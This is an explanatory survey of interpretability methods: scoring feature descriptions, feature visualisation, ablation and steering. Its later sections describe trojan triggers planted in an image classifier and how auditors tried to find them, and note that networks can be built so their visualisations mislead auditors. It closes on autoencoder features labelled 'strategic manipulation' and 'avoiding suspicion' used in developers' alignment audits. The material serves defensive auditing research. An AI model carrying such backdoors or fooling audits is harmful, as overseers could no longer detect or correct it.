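### Scores that do not depend on the description

A high score is evidence for a description only if the scorer needed the description to get it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The activating passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91 per cent of them. The marked tokens therefore usually include the ninth in activating passages, but almost never in other passages.

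A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, ignoring both the text and the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code, and the 0.979 figure depends partly on guesses about the software's version. If the marks on the non-activating passages are placed at random, the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880 and its lead over the language models is no longer statistically clear. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, reached 0.969.

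This doesn't show that the language models relied on the position of the mark. In the few cases where the position pointed to the wrong answer, 16 for each scorer, they rarely chose that answer. But a good score on such a test cannot rule out the use of a shortcut.

OpenAI's data from 2023 have a similar weakness. The files list each neuron's top-activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts gets a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so its score is somewhat inflated.

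A simple control is to shuffle the descriptions, so that each unit gets another unit's, and repeat the test. The score should drop sharply. Chen did this on passages cut from ordinary text at random points, so that position gave no clues. Over 49 features, a commercial decision model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion weights reached 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain real information about the features, though much less than a balanced accuracy above 0.8 might suggest.

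A description can pass this control and still fail to distinguish its unit from similar ones. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many features may share one adequate description. "Legal language" might predict fifty features in the same autoencoder about equally well. Shuffling across the whole layer would rarely reveal this, because most of the swapped descriptions concern something unrelated. A better check is to score the description on the units most similar to its own. The same paper cites evidence that automatic scores are about as high for autoencoders trained on language models with random weights. A good score therefore shows that a feature responds to something describable in the text, even if training the language model had no part in producing that feature.

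### Agents that revise their descriptions

Bills and colleagues found that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the unit's activations on them. Agent-based methods repeat this process many times. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 writes four candidate descriptions from the ten passages that most activate a feature. For each description, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the description is right, runs the text through the model under study, and reads the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the description, or tries another text. It can accept several descriptions, which suits features that respond to more than one thing.

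One feature of the language model Qwen3-4B had the description "English negative contractions using *n't*". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", but neither activated the feature, which turned out to respond to the ending of "can't". For a feature of Gemma 2 2B, the agent confirmed that code for locking shared data activates it in several programming languages, while a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door does not.

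Han and colleagues compared their descriptions with Neuronpedia's on ten random features from each of twelve layers, four in each of three models. Generative accuracy measures how often new text written from the description activates the feature, and predictive accuracy measures how well the description predicts activations on held-out text. The averages below give each layer equal weight.

| Description from | Generative accuracy | Predictive accuracy |
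|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| SAGE | 0.59 | 0.71 |

SAGE's large gain in generative accuracy may overstate its progress. Oikarinen and colleagues show that tests on generated inputs favour descriptions that are too narrow, because every input is generated to fit the description. "The exact word *terrestrial*" will do well on such a test even if the feature also fires on a dozen other words. SAGE's revisions mostly make descriptions narrower, so the gain of 0.07 on held-out text is probably more realistic. The agent's own experiments have a similar bias, since it mainly writes texts that should activate the feature.

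An agent that revises its description twenty times and tests each version on the same few texts may find one that fits by luck. The workflow in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) keeps count of the hypotheses it has tested, which helps a reader judge this risk. A final test on texts the agent has never seen would be better.

Evaluating the agents is also difficult. A common method is to check whether an agent reaches the same conclusion as a published human analysis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the agent may have memorised that analysis or relied on superficial cues, and that the human conclusion may be subjective or incomplete. Testing against fresh activations avoids memorisation, because nobody has published them, and avoids relying on the human conclusion, because they come from the model under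 study.

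## How far synthetic images reflect normal processing

A synthetic image can activate a unit strongly while producing activations in earlier layers that are very different from those photographs produce. Such an image shows something the unit responds to, but may be a poor guide to how the network processes ordinary pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, propose a test for this. They reason that an image synthesised for the cat class can explain how the network recognises cats only if it activates much the same paw and fur detectors as photographs of cats do.

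### Comparing activations layer by layer

The team tested GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1. They synthesised images for units in its last layer because each of these units has a known class. They compared any two images by calculating Spearman's rank correlation between their activations in a layer. This measure replaces each activation with its rank, so only the order matters. The lists (0, 2, 9) and (1, 3, 40) have a correlation of 1 because both rise from left to right. The correlation between unrelated orders is 0 on average.

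The test needs three averages for each layer:

- S, the correlation between two photographs of the same class;
- D, the correlation between photographs of different classes;
- V, the correlation between a class's synthetic images and its photographs.

The layer's score is then

score = (V − D) / (S − D)

A score of 1 means the synthetic images are as close to the class's photographs as those photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means they are only as close as photographs of other classes. If S is 0.5, D is 0.3 and V is 0.32, the score is 0.1. In this example, the synthetic images have something in common with the class's photographs, but hardly more than photographs of other classes do.

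The scores were close to 0 over roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would be. The scores rose in the last third. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same overall result.

Geirhos and colleagues would accept a difference in the earliest layers, which detect edges and textures. They object to the low scores in the middle of the network, where a useful picture of a cat should activate detectors for parts of cats. They also warn that the later rise doesn't show that the network processes both kinds of image in the same way, since different activations in one layer can produce similar ones in later layers. Some rise is expected anyway, because the search maximises the class score, which GoogLeNet calculates from its last layers.

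### Repeating the test

The paper gives enough detail for a reader to repeat the procedure:

1. Choose ten of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random.
2. Synthesise ten images for each class. The team used Lucent with 512 steps and its standard random transformations.
3. Take the 50 validation photographs of each class and discard those that the network misclassifies.
4. Record the activations for every image at each of GoogLeNet's 138 layers and sub-layers.
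5. Calculate S from every tenth pair of photographs of the same class, D from every hundredth pair of different classes, and V from every fifth pair of a synthetic image and a photograph.
6. Convert the averages to scores, leaving out layers where S and D differ by less than 0.01.
7. Smooth the resulting curve by averaging over seven neighbouring layers.

The sampling in step 5 saves a lot of time. GoogLeNet's largest layer has 802,816 activations, and one rank correlation there takes about a third of a second. At that rate, comparing every pair of validation photographs from different classes at every layer would take about 172 billion correlations and 1,800 years. Using only ten classes and this sampling leaves at most about 3,350 pairs per layer, which would take less than two days in total even if every layer were as slow as the largest.

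Step 6 needs care when S and D are close. If S is 0.12 and D is 0.10, the layer stays in the analysis, but a change of only 0.01 in V moves its score by 0.5. Such small gaps are most likely in early layers, because edges occur in photographs of every class. The paper also plots S, D and V themselves, so readers can see which scores depend on a small gap.

### Other explanations for the low scores

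A reviewer of the paper asked whether synthetic images score badly only because they look unlike anything in the training data. To check, the team recalculated S and D with two other photograph collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are 10 to 15 per cent less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than synthetic images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

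The team concludes that an ordinary shift in the data can't explain the result, but allows that synthetic images may be much further from the training data than NINCO is. Each pair of photographs in the control came from the same collection, so the control shows only that unfamiliar photographs resemble one another, not that they resemble familiar ones. Comparing an ImageNet-V2 cat with an ImageNet cat would be closer to the original test. Paintings and line drawings of cats would be even more useful. If they also scored near 0 in the middle layers, the test would be measuring visual style as well as how the network recognises a cat.

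The experiment tested one visualisation method on the output units for ten classes in one network. Its results may not apply to a texture detector in an early layer, which has few layers before it and whose preferred input may consist of that texture. To test a hidden unit, which has no class, a user could replace the class photographs with photographs that activate the unit strongly, and compare only the layers before it.

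Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. This is a fair summary of the results for GoogLeNet's class pictures, but it is a broad claim about the method as a whole, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

A high score would not prove that a synthetic picture shows what a unit detects. If all the photographs in a class show cows on grass, a synthetic picture of the same scene could score well in every layer even though the unit responds only to the grass.

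### Tests with newer methods

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeats the comparison, using Pearson correlation averaged over all layers. Conventional visualisations again did badly. The paper's own method did much better. It starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and searches for

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖]

where a is the unit's activation and h(x) is the list of activations in a chosen earlier layer. The penalty keeps that layer's activations close to those for the photograph. The software also applies the same random transformations to both images at each step.

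The resulting images were even closer to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other, and the paper calls them "supernatural". An image can be this close because it exaggerates what is typical of the class, without being more natural than a photograph. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a pattern shared by the whole class and an equally large amount of variation unique to that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but an image with only the shared pattern has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them.

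Part of the method's success probably follows from its design, because the search starts from natural activations and the penalty keeps it near them in one layer. The paper's results for different penalty strengths (λ) fit this explanation. With no penalty, the images became more like ordinary visualisations. A very strong penalty gave high similarity in early layers but lower similarity in late ones, and a moderate penalty worked best.

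These images can still mislead. The search changed a photograph of an iguana considerably to raise the activation of the school bus class, although the iguana had suppressed that class. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the original photograph. To prevent this, the paper shows the changes only where a separate attribution map marks the photograph as relevant to the unit.

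Some results from Görgün and colleagues also bear on normal processing, though they are not layer-by-layer comparisons. ResNet-50 assigned only 21 per cent of Fourier pictures to the class they were made for, and DenseNet-121, another image classifier, assigned 16 per cent correctly. For a photograph of a tiger, ResNet-50's second-ranked class was "tiger cat", but for a MACO picture of a tiger it was "apiary", with a probability of 16 per cent. ResNet-50 classified a MACO picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" second. These pictures evidently activate detectors that photographs of the same animals do not.

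The team also plotted activations from the layer before ResNet-50's output for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five clusters, and the Fourier pictures for all five breeds gathered at one point away from them. This is worse agreement than GoogLeNet's rising scores might have suggested for a layer so late in a network. The plot is only a rough guide because it uses t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and preserves neighbours better than distances.

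VITAL's pictures fell near the centre of the correct clusters. But VITAL matches activations that include the output of the last block of layers, so this result also follows partly from the method itself. A fairer test would compare activations in layers that VITAL did not match.

### What a function's extremes can tell a user

Better synthesis might raise these scores, so Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a user could learn from a perfect visualisation. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the search has found the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, x_max and x_min, and those activations, f_max and f_min. They then ask how well a user could predict f(x) for another image from these four items.

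A guess of the halfway value, (f_max + f_min) / 2, is never wrong by more than half the range between the extremes. No rule can guarantee a smaller error if the user knows only that f is a neural network, according to the paper's first theorem. For any prediction rule and any network, there is another network with the same four items for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

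Two functions of a single pixel show why:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

The functions f₁ and f₂ are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so they can have the same visualisation. At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. A rule that uses only the visualisation must make the same prediction for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The user also can't tell whether the activation at 0.5 is closer to the highest or the lowest value, which is the paper's second theorem. The functions have flat stretches, so a search might report other points as their extremes, but tilting those stretches slightly would remove the ties and hardly change the result.

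The difficulty remains for much simpler units. An affine function multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds the results and may add a constant. Suppose two units each take two pixels, x and y:

g(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y

h(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y

Both g and h are lowest at (0, 0), with an activation of 0, and highest at (1, 1), with an activation of 1, so the preferred input for each is two white pixels. The visualisation doesn't show that g depends almost entirely on the first pixel and h on the second. With only the first pixel white, at (1, 0), g is 0.9 and h is 0.1. The best single prediction for both at that point is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 for each.

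Geirhos and colleagues use a different pair, x and 1 − y. Both have their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first equals 1 and the second equals 0. They state in their proof that an affine function can always be recovered when its minimum is at (0, 0). The functions g and h show that this is wrong when the maximum is at (1, 1), so visualisations are unreliable for more affine functions than Geirhos and colleagues claim.

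The table summarises what different kinds of prior knowledge guarantee.

| What the user knows about f | Worst error of the best possible rule | Can the user always tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is a neural network | Half the range | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as pixels get brighter | Half the range | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | At least a quarter of the range | No |
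| It is affine, with two or more pixels | Up to half the range | No |
| It is affine with one pixel, or constant | None | Yes |

A strict enough limit on how quickly the activation can change may also help. Suppose a function of one pixel rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If its slope can never exceed 1, it must be a straight line, and the user can predict every value. If the slope can reach 2, both f₁ and f₂ are possible, so the user can no longer be sure of the values in between.

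### Why the theorems don't rule out useful pictures

The theorems cover predictions made from the extremes alone, but a user with access to the network can also run it at (1, 0), which distinguishes g from h. Regularisation can help too. With a penalty of ½(x² + y²), the preferred inputs become (0.9, 0.1) for g and (0.1, 0.9) for h, which are exactly the units' weights. The paper acknowledges that regularisation can make affine functions predictable, but most units in a deep network are not affine.

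Geirhos and colleagues point out that top-activating photographs have the same theoretical weakness. Two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave differently close to them. Photographs would pass the layer-by-layer test, since the network processes them as it processes other photographs, but they don't guarantee correct predictions either.

The results also concern the worst case, since they show that a misleading counterpart exists for almost every function but not how often training produces one. They are therefore compatible with Borowski and colleagues' finding that people who saw synthetic images of GoogLeNet's channels made better-than-chance predictions. Geirhos and colleagues argue that anyone who does well on one function would do correspondingly badly on its counterpart, but this would matter little in practice if training rarely produced the counterparts.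 They reply that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, which is true of f₁ and f₂, but they leave open how likely a network is to learn them.

Researchers have looked for signs that some units are safer to interpret than others. If simple functions are more predictable, people should be better at predicting the responses of units that behave almost linearly. For each of 84 GoogLeNet units, the researchers started searches from the 20 photographs that activated it most strongly and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. The gradient of an exactly linear unit would not turn at all. The less the gradient turned in the first few steps, the better people had predicted the unit's responses in an earlier study. The rank correlation between turning and prediction accuracy was −0.36.

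This would be an easy way to identify units whose pictures deserve more trust, but the evidence is weak, and the team calls it preliminary. The correlation weakened when the team included all 512 steps, and a second measure of linearity, based on how far the search strayed from a straight line, barely correlated with people's performance (0.02). Repeating the test on other units, with the number of steps fixed beforehand, would show whether the relationship is real.

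### Exploration, confirmation and outside audits

*Don't trust your eyes* recommends using feature visualisation to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them. If a picture shows fur, for example, "fur" is a reasonable description to test on new photographs. A second synthetic picture showing fur adds little evidence, because the same search may have reached it through the same unusual activations. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend always combining the pictures with other evidence, such as dataset photographs, and ask developers of new visualisation methods to run the layer-by-layer test.

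Outside auditors need more caution, because they may not be able to assume that the developer is honest. Researchers have built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to their behaviour on natural images, so an auditor cannot rely on visualisations alone. This counts against the proposal in Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey to make feature visualisation part of the standard testing of AI applications. Adding top-activating photographs does not fully solve the problem, since a dishonest developer could make those misleading too. An auditor would probably learn more by choosing test inputs independently and measuring the network's responses.

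## From what a unit detects to what the model does

A unit's activation depends on the layers before it, while its effect on the output depends on the layers after it, so a unit can be active without affecting the output. In the MicroLens experiment, for example, *Texas* was readable at a position where the model didn't use it.

### A unit with no effect on the answer

Suppose a network sorts photographs of rooms into bedrooms and offices, and its last hidden layer has three units, which detect beds, lamps and desks. The class scores are

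bedroom = 2 × bed + lamp

office = 3 × desk + lamp

A photograph of a bedroom activates the bed unit at 4, the lamp unit at 4 and the desk unit at 1. A photograph of an office activates the same units at 0, 4 and 1. The table shows the two scores when someone changes one unit and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Bedroom photograph (bedroom, office) | Office photograph (bedroom, office) |
|---|---|---|
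| None | 12, 7 | 4, 7 |
| Lamp set to 0 | 8, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Bed set to 0 | 4, 7 | 4, 7 |
| Bed set to its average of 2 | 8, 7 | 8, 7 |
| Bed raised by 4 | 20, 7 | 12, 7 |

In a viewer, the lamp unit is as bright as the bed unit for the first photograph, and its top-activating examples would all contain lamps. Yet setting it to 0 lowers both scores by 4 and never changes the answer. If the network had a third class, "cellar", whose score did not depend on the lamp unit, the unit would help tell furnished rooms from cellars. A finding of "no effect" therefore applies only to the inputs and outputs tested.

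### Ablation and steering step by step

The hook that records a unit's activation can also replace it, so the test needs little extra software:

1. Write down which output should change, in which direction and on which inputs.
2. Choose some inputs on which the unit fires strongly and some on which it doesn't.
3. Run the network unchanged and record all the output scores.
4. Replace the unit's activation with 0 or with its average, let the later layers run as usual, and record the scores again.
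5. Repeat step 4 with random units from the same layer.
6. Compare the change in the expected output with the changes in all the others.

For steering, the user adds to or subtracts from the activation in step 4, trying several amounts. It makes sense to start within the unit's normal range, because a very large change may disrupt the later layers regardless of what the unit detects.

Replacing a unit's activation with 0 can give a different result from replacing it with the unit's average. In the table, setting the bed unit to 0 causes a mistake on the bedroom photograph, while setting it to its average causes one on the office photograph. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two methods in convolutional networks trained on small photographs and found that using the average did significantly more damage. The table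 suggests a reason. Units followed by a ReLU are at 0 on many inputs, so setting a unit to 0 changes only the inputs on which it was active, whereas setting it to its average changes nearly all of them. For a unit that normally stays around 7, 0 would be an unusual value, so the average is safer. Copying the activation from another randomly chosen input always gives a value the unit takes in practice.

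Removing random units shows how much damage any removal would do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed the units that mattered most to a class from a network that recognises places. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference. They also found that units with larger weights did more damage when removed, so a fair comparison uses random units with weights of similar size.

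Steering can show that later layers respond to a unit even when the network didn't use that unit to recognise the original image. Raising the bed unit's activation by 4 makes the network classify the office image as a bedroom, but without steering the unit's activation on that image is 0, so ablating it changes nothing.

### Selective units and important units

A unit that responds to only one class looks like an important part of the network. Morcos and colleagues tested this by measuring each unit's class selectivity,

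selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and r is its average for all the other classes. Averages of 9 and 1 give a selectivity of 0.8, and equal averages give 0. The team then set units to 0 one at a time and measured how much worse the network became.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing selective channels was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesising their preferred inputs, may be misleading. They acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes,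 not for features such as fur or wheels.

Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing a unit. One conv5 unit in their AlexNet, trained on 365 kinds of place, responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over 365 classes, these two losses lower overall accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

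The large losses look real because the classes that lost the most accuracy matched the units' top images, while the few that gained had no connection with them. This check was needed because the largest of 365 changes will always be fairly large, even if the changes are partly noise. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier result, since selectivity predicted the loss in overall accuracy poorly, although it predicted the largest loss for a single class well.

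In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended this to groups of units. Their network also recognises 365 kinds of scene, and its last convolutional layer has 512 units. They ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt recognition of a class on the training photographs, then measured the effect of removing groups on new photographs. Testing on new photographs matters because a unit can look important by chance on the ones used to choose it.

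| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the first results column and 0.27 per cent in the second. The four most important units for the ski resort class detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing each class's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent across all classes, so the ski resort result is typical.

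Bau and colleagues selected these units by their effect and then found that the labels made sense. A user of a feature viewer starts from a label and has to guess the effect, which is harder. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* argues that removing a labelled unit usually reduces a class's performance by only about 8 per cent, and infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units from a ResNet would probably do little harm. The paper is right that a label alone doesn't establish a unit's function, but its inference about the aeroplane units is risky, because the ski resort results show that removing a group of units can do far more harm than removing one.

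The 2020 paper also has a test that starts from labels, using a network that generates pictures of churches. Turning off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact, and the network drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. These results are good evidence that the labels are right and that the surrounding scene influences what a unit does.

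### When other units hide the effect

Redundancy can make an important unit look unimportant. Suppose the room classifier has a fourth unit, for pillows, which also adds twice its activation to the bedroom score. If its activation for the bedroom photograph is 4, the scores become 20 and 7. Removing either the bed unit or the pillow unit leaves 12 against 7, so the answer is still "bedroom". Removing both leaves 4 against 7, and the answer changes. Someone who tests one unit at a time and records only the answer would conclude that neither matters. Recording the scores would show that each removal lowers the bedroom score by 8, and removing units in groups would show that either unit is enough to keep the answer at "bedroom".

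Compensation by a later layer can hide even the change in score. Suppose the pillow unit now affects the bedroom score only through a backup unit in the next layer:

backup = max(0, pillow − bed)

bedroom = 2 × bed + 2 × backup + lamp

When the bed and pillow units are both at 4, the backup unit is at 0 and the bedroom score is 12. If the user sets the bed unit to 0, the backup rises to 4 and the score stays at 12. To detect this compensation, the user can set the bed unit to 0 while holding the backup at 0, which lowers the score to 4. The first test shows what would happen without the bed unit, and the second shows how the network reached its answer on this photograph.

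Redundancy may explain some disagreements about selectivity. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study in which removing single units gave results consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues, but removing many in succession showed selectivity to be mildly beneficial. Another study found that removing units tuned to particular edge angles hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

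Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity in the training loss. The networks didn't need selective units to perform well, and learning them sometimes made performance worse. A trained network may depend on its bed unit, as the youth hostel result suggests, even though another network could do the same job without one.

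### Editing learned features

*SALVE*, from December 2025, applies these tests to learned features. It trains an autoencoder on the layer just before the classifier in a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, and finds the feature with the strongest average activation for each class. To suppress a feature, it changes the classifier's weights permanently:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

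Here c is the size of the feature's direction at the activation that this weight multiplies, and α is the strength of the edit. If c is 0.5, an α of 1 halves the weight and an α of 2 removes it.

Suppressing the church feature lowered accuracy on churches to nearly zero but hardly affected the other nine classes. For a photograph with both a church and a golf ball, the model's answer changed from "church" to "golf ball". The method also worked on a vision transformer, and on a set of 100 classes, though with more unintended effects.

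The edited layer feeds directly into the class scores, and the classifier already has one direction for each class, so finding a feature that controls a class is much easier here than in the middle of a network. Steering the same feature while the network runs worked equally well, and so did ROME, an editing method that doesn't use learned features. Successful control is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. The similar editing scores of restricted and fully trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B also suggest this.

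A feature shared by several classes was more informative. Its top-activating photographs show tower-like shapes, both church towers and column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but barely affected accuracy on churches. *SALVE* attributes the difference to redundancy, since churches also have features such as steeples and stained glass. The photographs alone would not have revealed this difference. Suppressing the feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, while strengthening it slightly lowered that accuracy. Because the effect reversed, chance is a less likely explanation.

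*SALVE* measures a class's dependence on a feature by the smallest α that brings the class score to 0, ignoring the class's constant term. Suppose the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2, where each product is a weight times an activation, and c is 0.5 for the first product and 0.1 for the second. The score starts at 8 and at first falls by 3.2 for each unit of α, so a straight-line estimate has it reaching 0 at α = 2.5. But the first product reaches 0 at α = 2 and can't go lower, so the score doesn't reach 0 until the second product does, at α = 10. The straight-line estimate is therefore only a lower bound, as the paper also found. The model's answer can change well before the score reaches 0, because another class's score may overtake it.

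### Dumbbells with arms attached

All these tests start with a unit or class that somebody has already chosen. Finding a fault that nobody has described is harder. In the best-known success, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesised images for the dumbbell class of a network they had designed. The images contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. Their paper, *Inceptionism*, suggests that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

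This picture raises a useful suspicion. Arms aren't part of a dumbbell, and no one had to think of them beforehand. But the picture shows only that arms raise the class score. If a dumbbell alone gives a score of 8, an arm adds 3 and the next-highest class scores 6, the search will draw both, even though the network recognises a lone dumbbell correctly. Mordvintsev and colleagues don't report testing the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor, or of arms holding something else, which would show whether it makes mistakes.

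The mistake was also easy to spot because most people know what a dumbbell looks like. A wrong detail in a synthetic picture of a rare beetle or a medical scan would be much easier to miss.

### Finding planted triggers

Researchers can measure how often such discoveries succeed by planting faults in a network and seeing whether people find them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, each linking a trigger in the picture to a wrong class. They altered or relabelled a small share of the ImageNet photographs, about 1 in 3,000 for most triggers, then trained the network for two more passes through the data. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

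| Type of trigger (4 of each) | Example | How often the triggers work |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into any picture gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Any picture redrawn in the style of a jaguar image gives "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the picture gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers work only on one class of picture. For example, a green star makes the model label a picture of a wallet as an orangutan but doesn't have this effect on pictures of other objects.

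The team compared nine ways of synthesising or assembling revealing images. Four used feature visualisation to search for images that activate either the wrong class's output unit or units in the layer before it, with two ways of representing the image. The other five, which were new or came from research on attacks, search for a patch that makes the network give the wrong class when added to other pictures. One of these, SNAFUE, then looks for natural images that the network represents similarly to the patch.

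For each trigger, people saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options. Each of the nine methods had its own group of 100 people, and another group saw the images from all nine. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The best single method scored 49 per cent. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, that score means they recognised it about 42 per cent of the time.

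Feature visualisation in Fourier space gave no convincing evidence of success. A version that generates the picture with a small network did much better when it targeted the output unit, and was among the best methods on average. None of the nine methods worked for style triggers, although these changed the network's answer more reliably than forks or apples did.

Images for inner units were less helpful than images for the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several units, and that pictures of many units contain too much irrelevant detail. How they chose the units may also have contributed. They doubled each unit's activation on ordinary validation photographs and kept the ten units that raised the wrong class most. This procedure would probably have missed a unit that fires only on the smiley emoji, because its activation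 on those photographs would be 0 and doubling it would have no effect.

People in this test knew which class was wrong and had the right answer among eight options. Someone looking for an unknown fault has neither advantage, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes to check. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers create unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. But the people in the test had only ten images per trigger and couldn't run the network. An expert could try a suspected trigger on new pictures and see within seconds whether it worked.

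The planted triggers were also an easy test for attribution tools. Even when given pictures containing the trigger, most of the 16 tools struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

### The 2024 competition

A competition then invited entrants to beat the 49 per cent record with new methods and to identify four further triggers that the organisers kept secret. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, each entrant could make only one guess per secret trigger, so nobody could work through a list. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the guesses.

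| Entry | Spoon (gives "lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TextCAVs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FEUD | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prototype Generation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SNAFUE | Yes | No | No | No |

The entrants got 15 of the 20 guesses right without multiple-choice options, which is better than the 2023 results would suggest. But all four secret triggers were natural features, and the methods start from the affected class.

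RFLA-Gen2, from Yun and colleagues, also set a new record on the original 12 triggers. It trains an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer, and penalises patches that resemble the wrong class, because otherwise the patch it produces for a lawn mower trigger could just be a picture of a lawn mower.

TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP, an image-and-text model, to convert a word into a direction in the network's activations, then calculates how much a small step in that direction would raise the class score. It ranks the words by how much more sensitive the altered network is to them than an ordinary ImageNet network is. Salmon-related words probably affect the salmon score in both networks, but "chair" should affect it only in the altered one.

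RFLA-Gen2 also compared the altered network with a clean one. Both entries that found every secret trigger therefore had a clean network for comparison, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model may not have. Prototype Generation is closer to ordinary feature visualisation and found three triggers without a clean network. But its pictures tended to show normal features of the class instead of the trigger, and its developers expect this to make the method hard to use on a large scale.

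Across the benchmark and the competition, people found every patch and natural-feature trigger with the help of at least one method, but style triggers remained hard to find. Casper and colleagues aren't sure whether current methods fail to reveal styles or people can't recognise them in the pictures.

### Feature viewers in developers' audits

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety test results, Anthropic reports experimenting with sparse autoencoder features during the alignment assessment. It used them alongside attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, and activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

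*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to the summary, Anthropic used gradients to identify the features that affected the output. The usual calculation multiplies a feature's activation by its gradient. A feature with an activation of 20 and a gradient of 0.01 then scores 0.2, and one with an activation of 6 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 3, so the feature with the highest activation in the viewer may not be the one that affects the output most.

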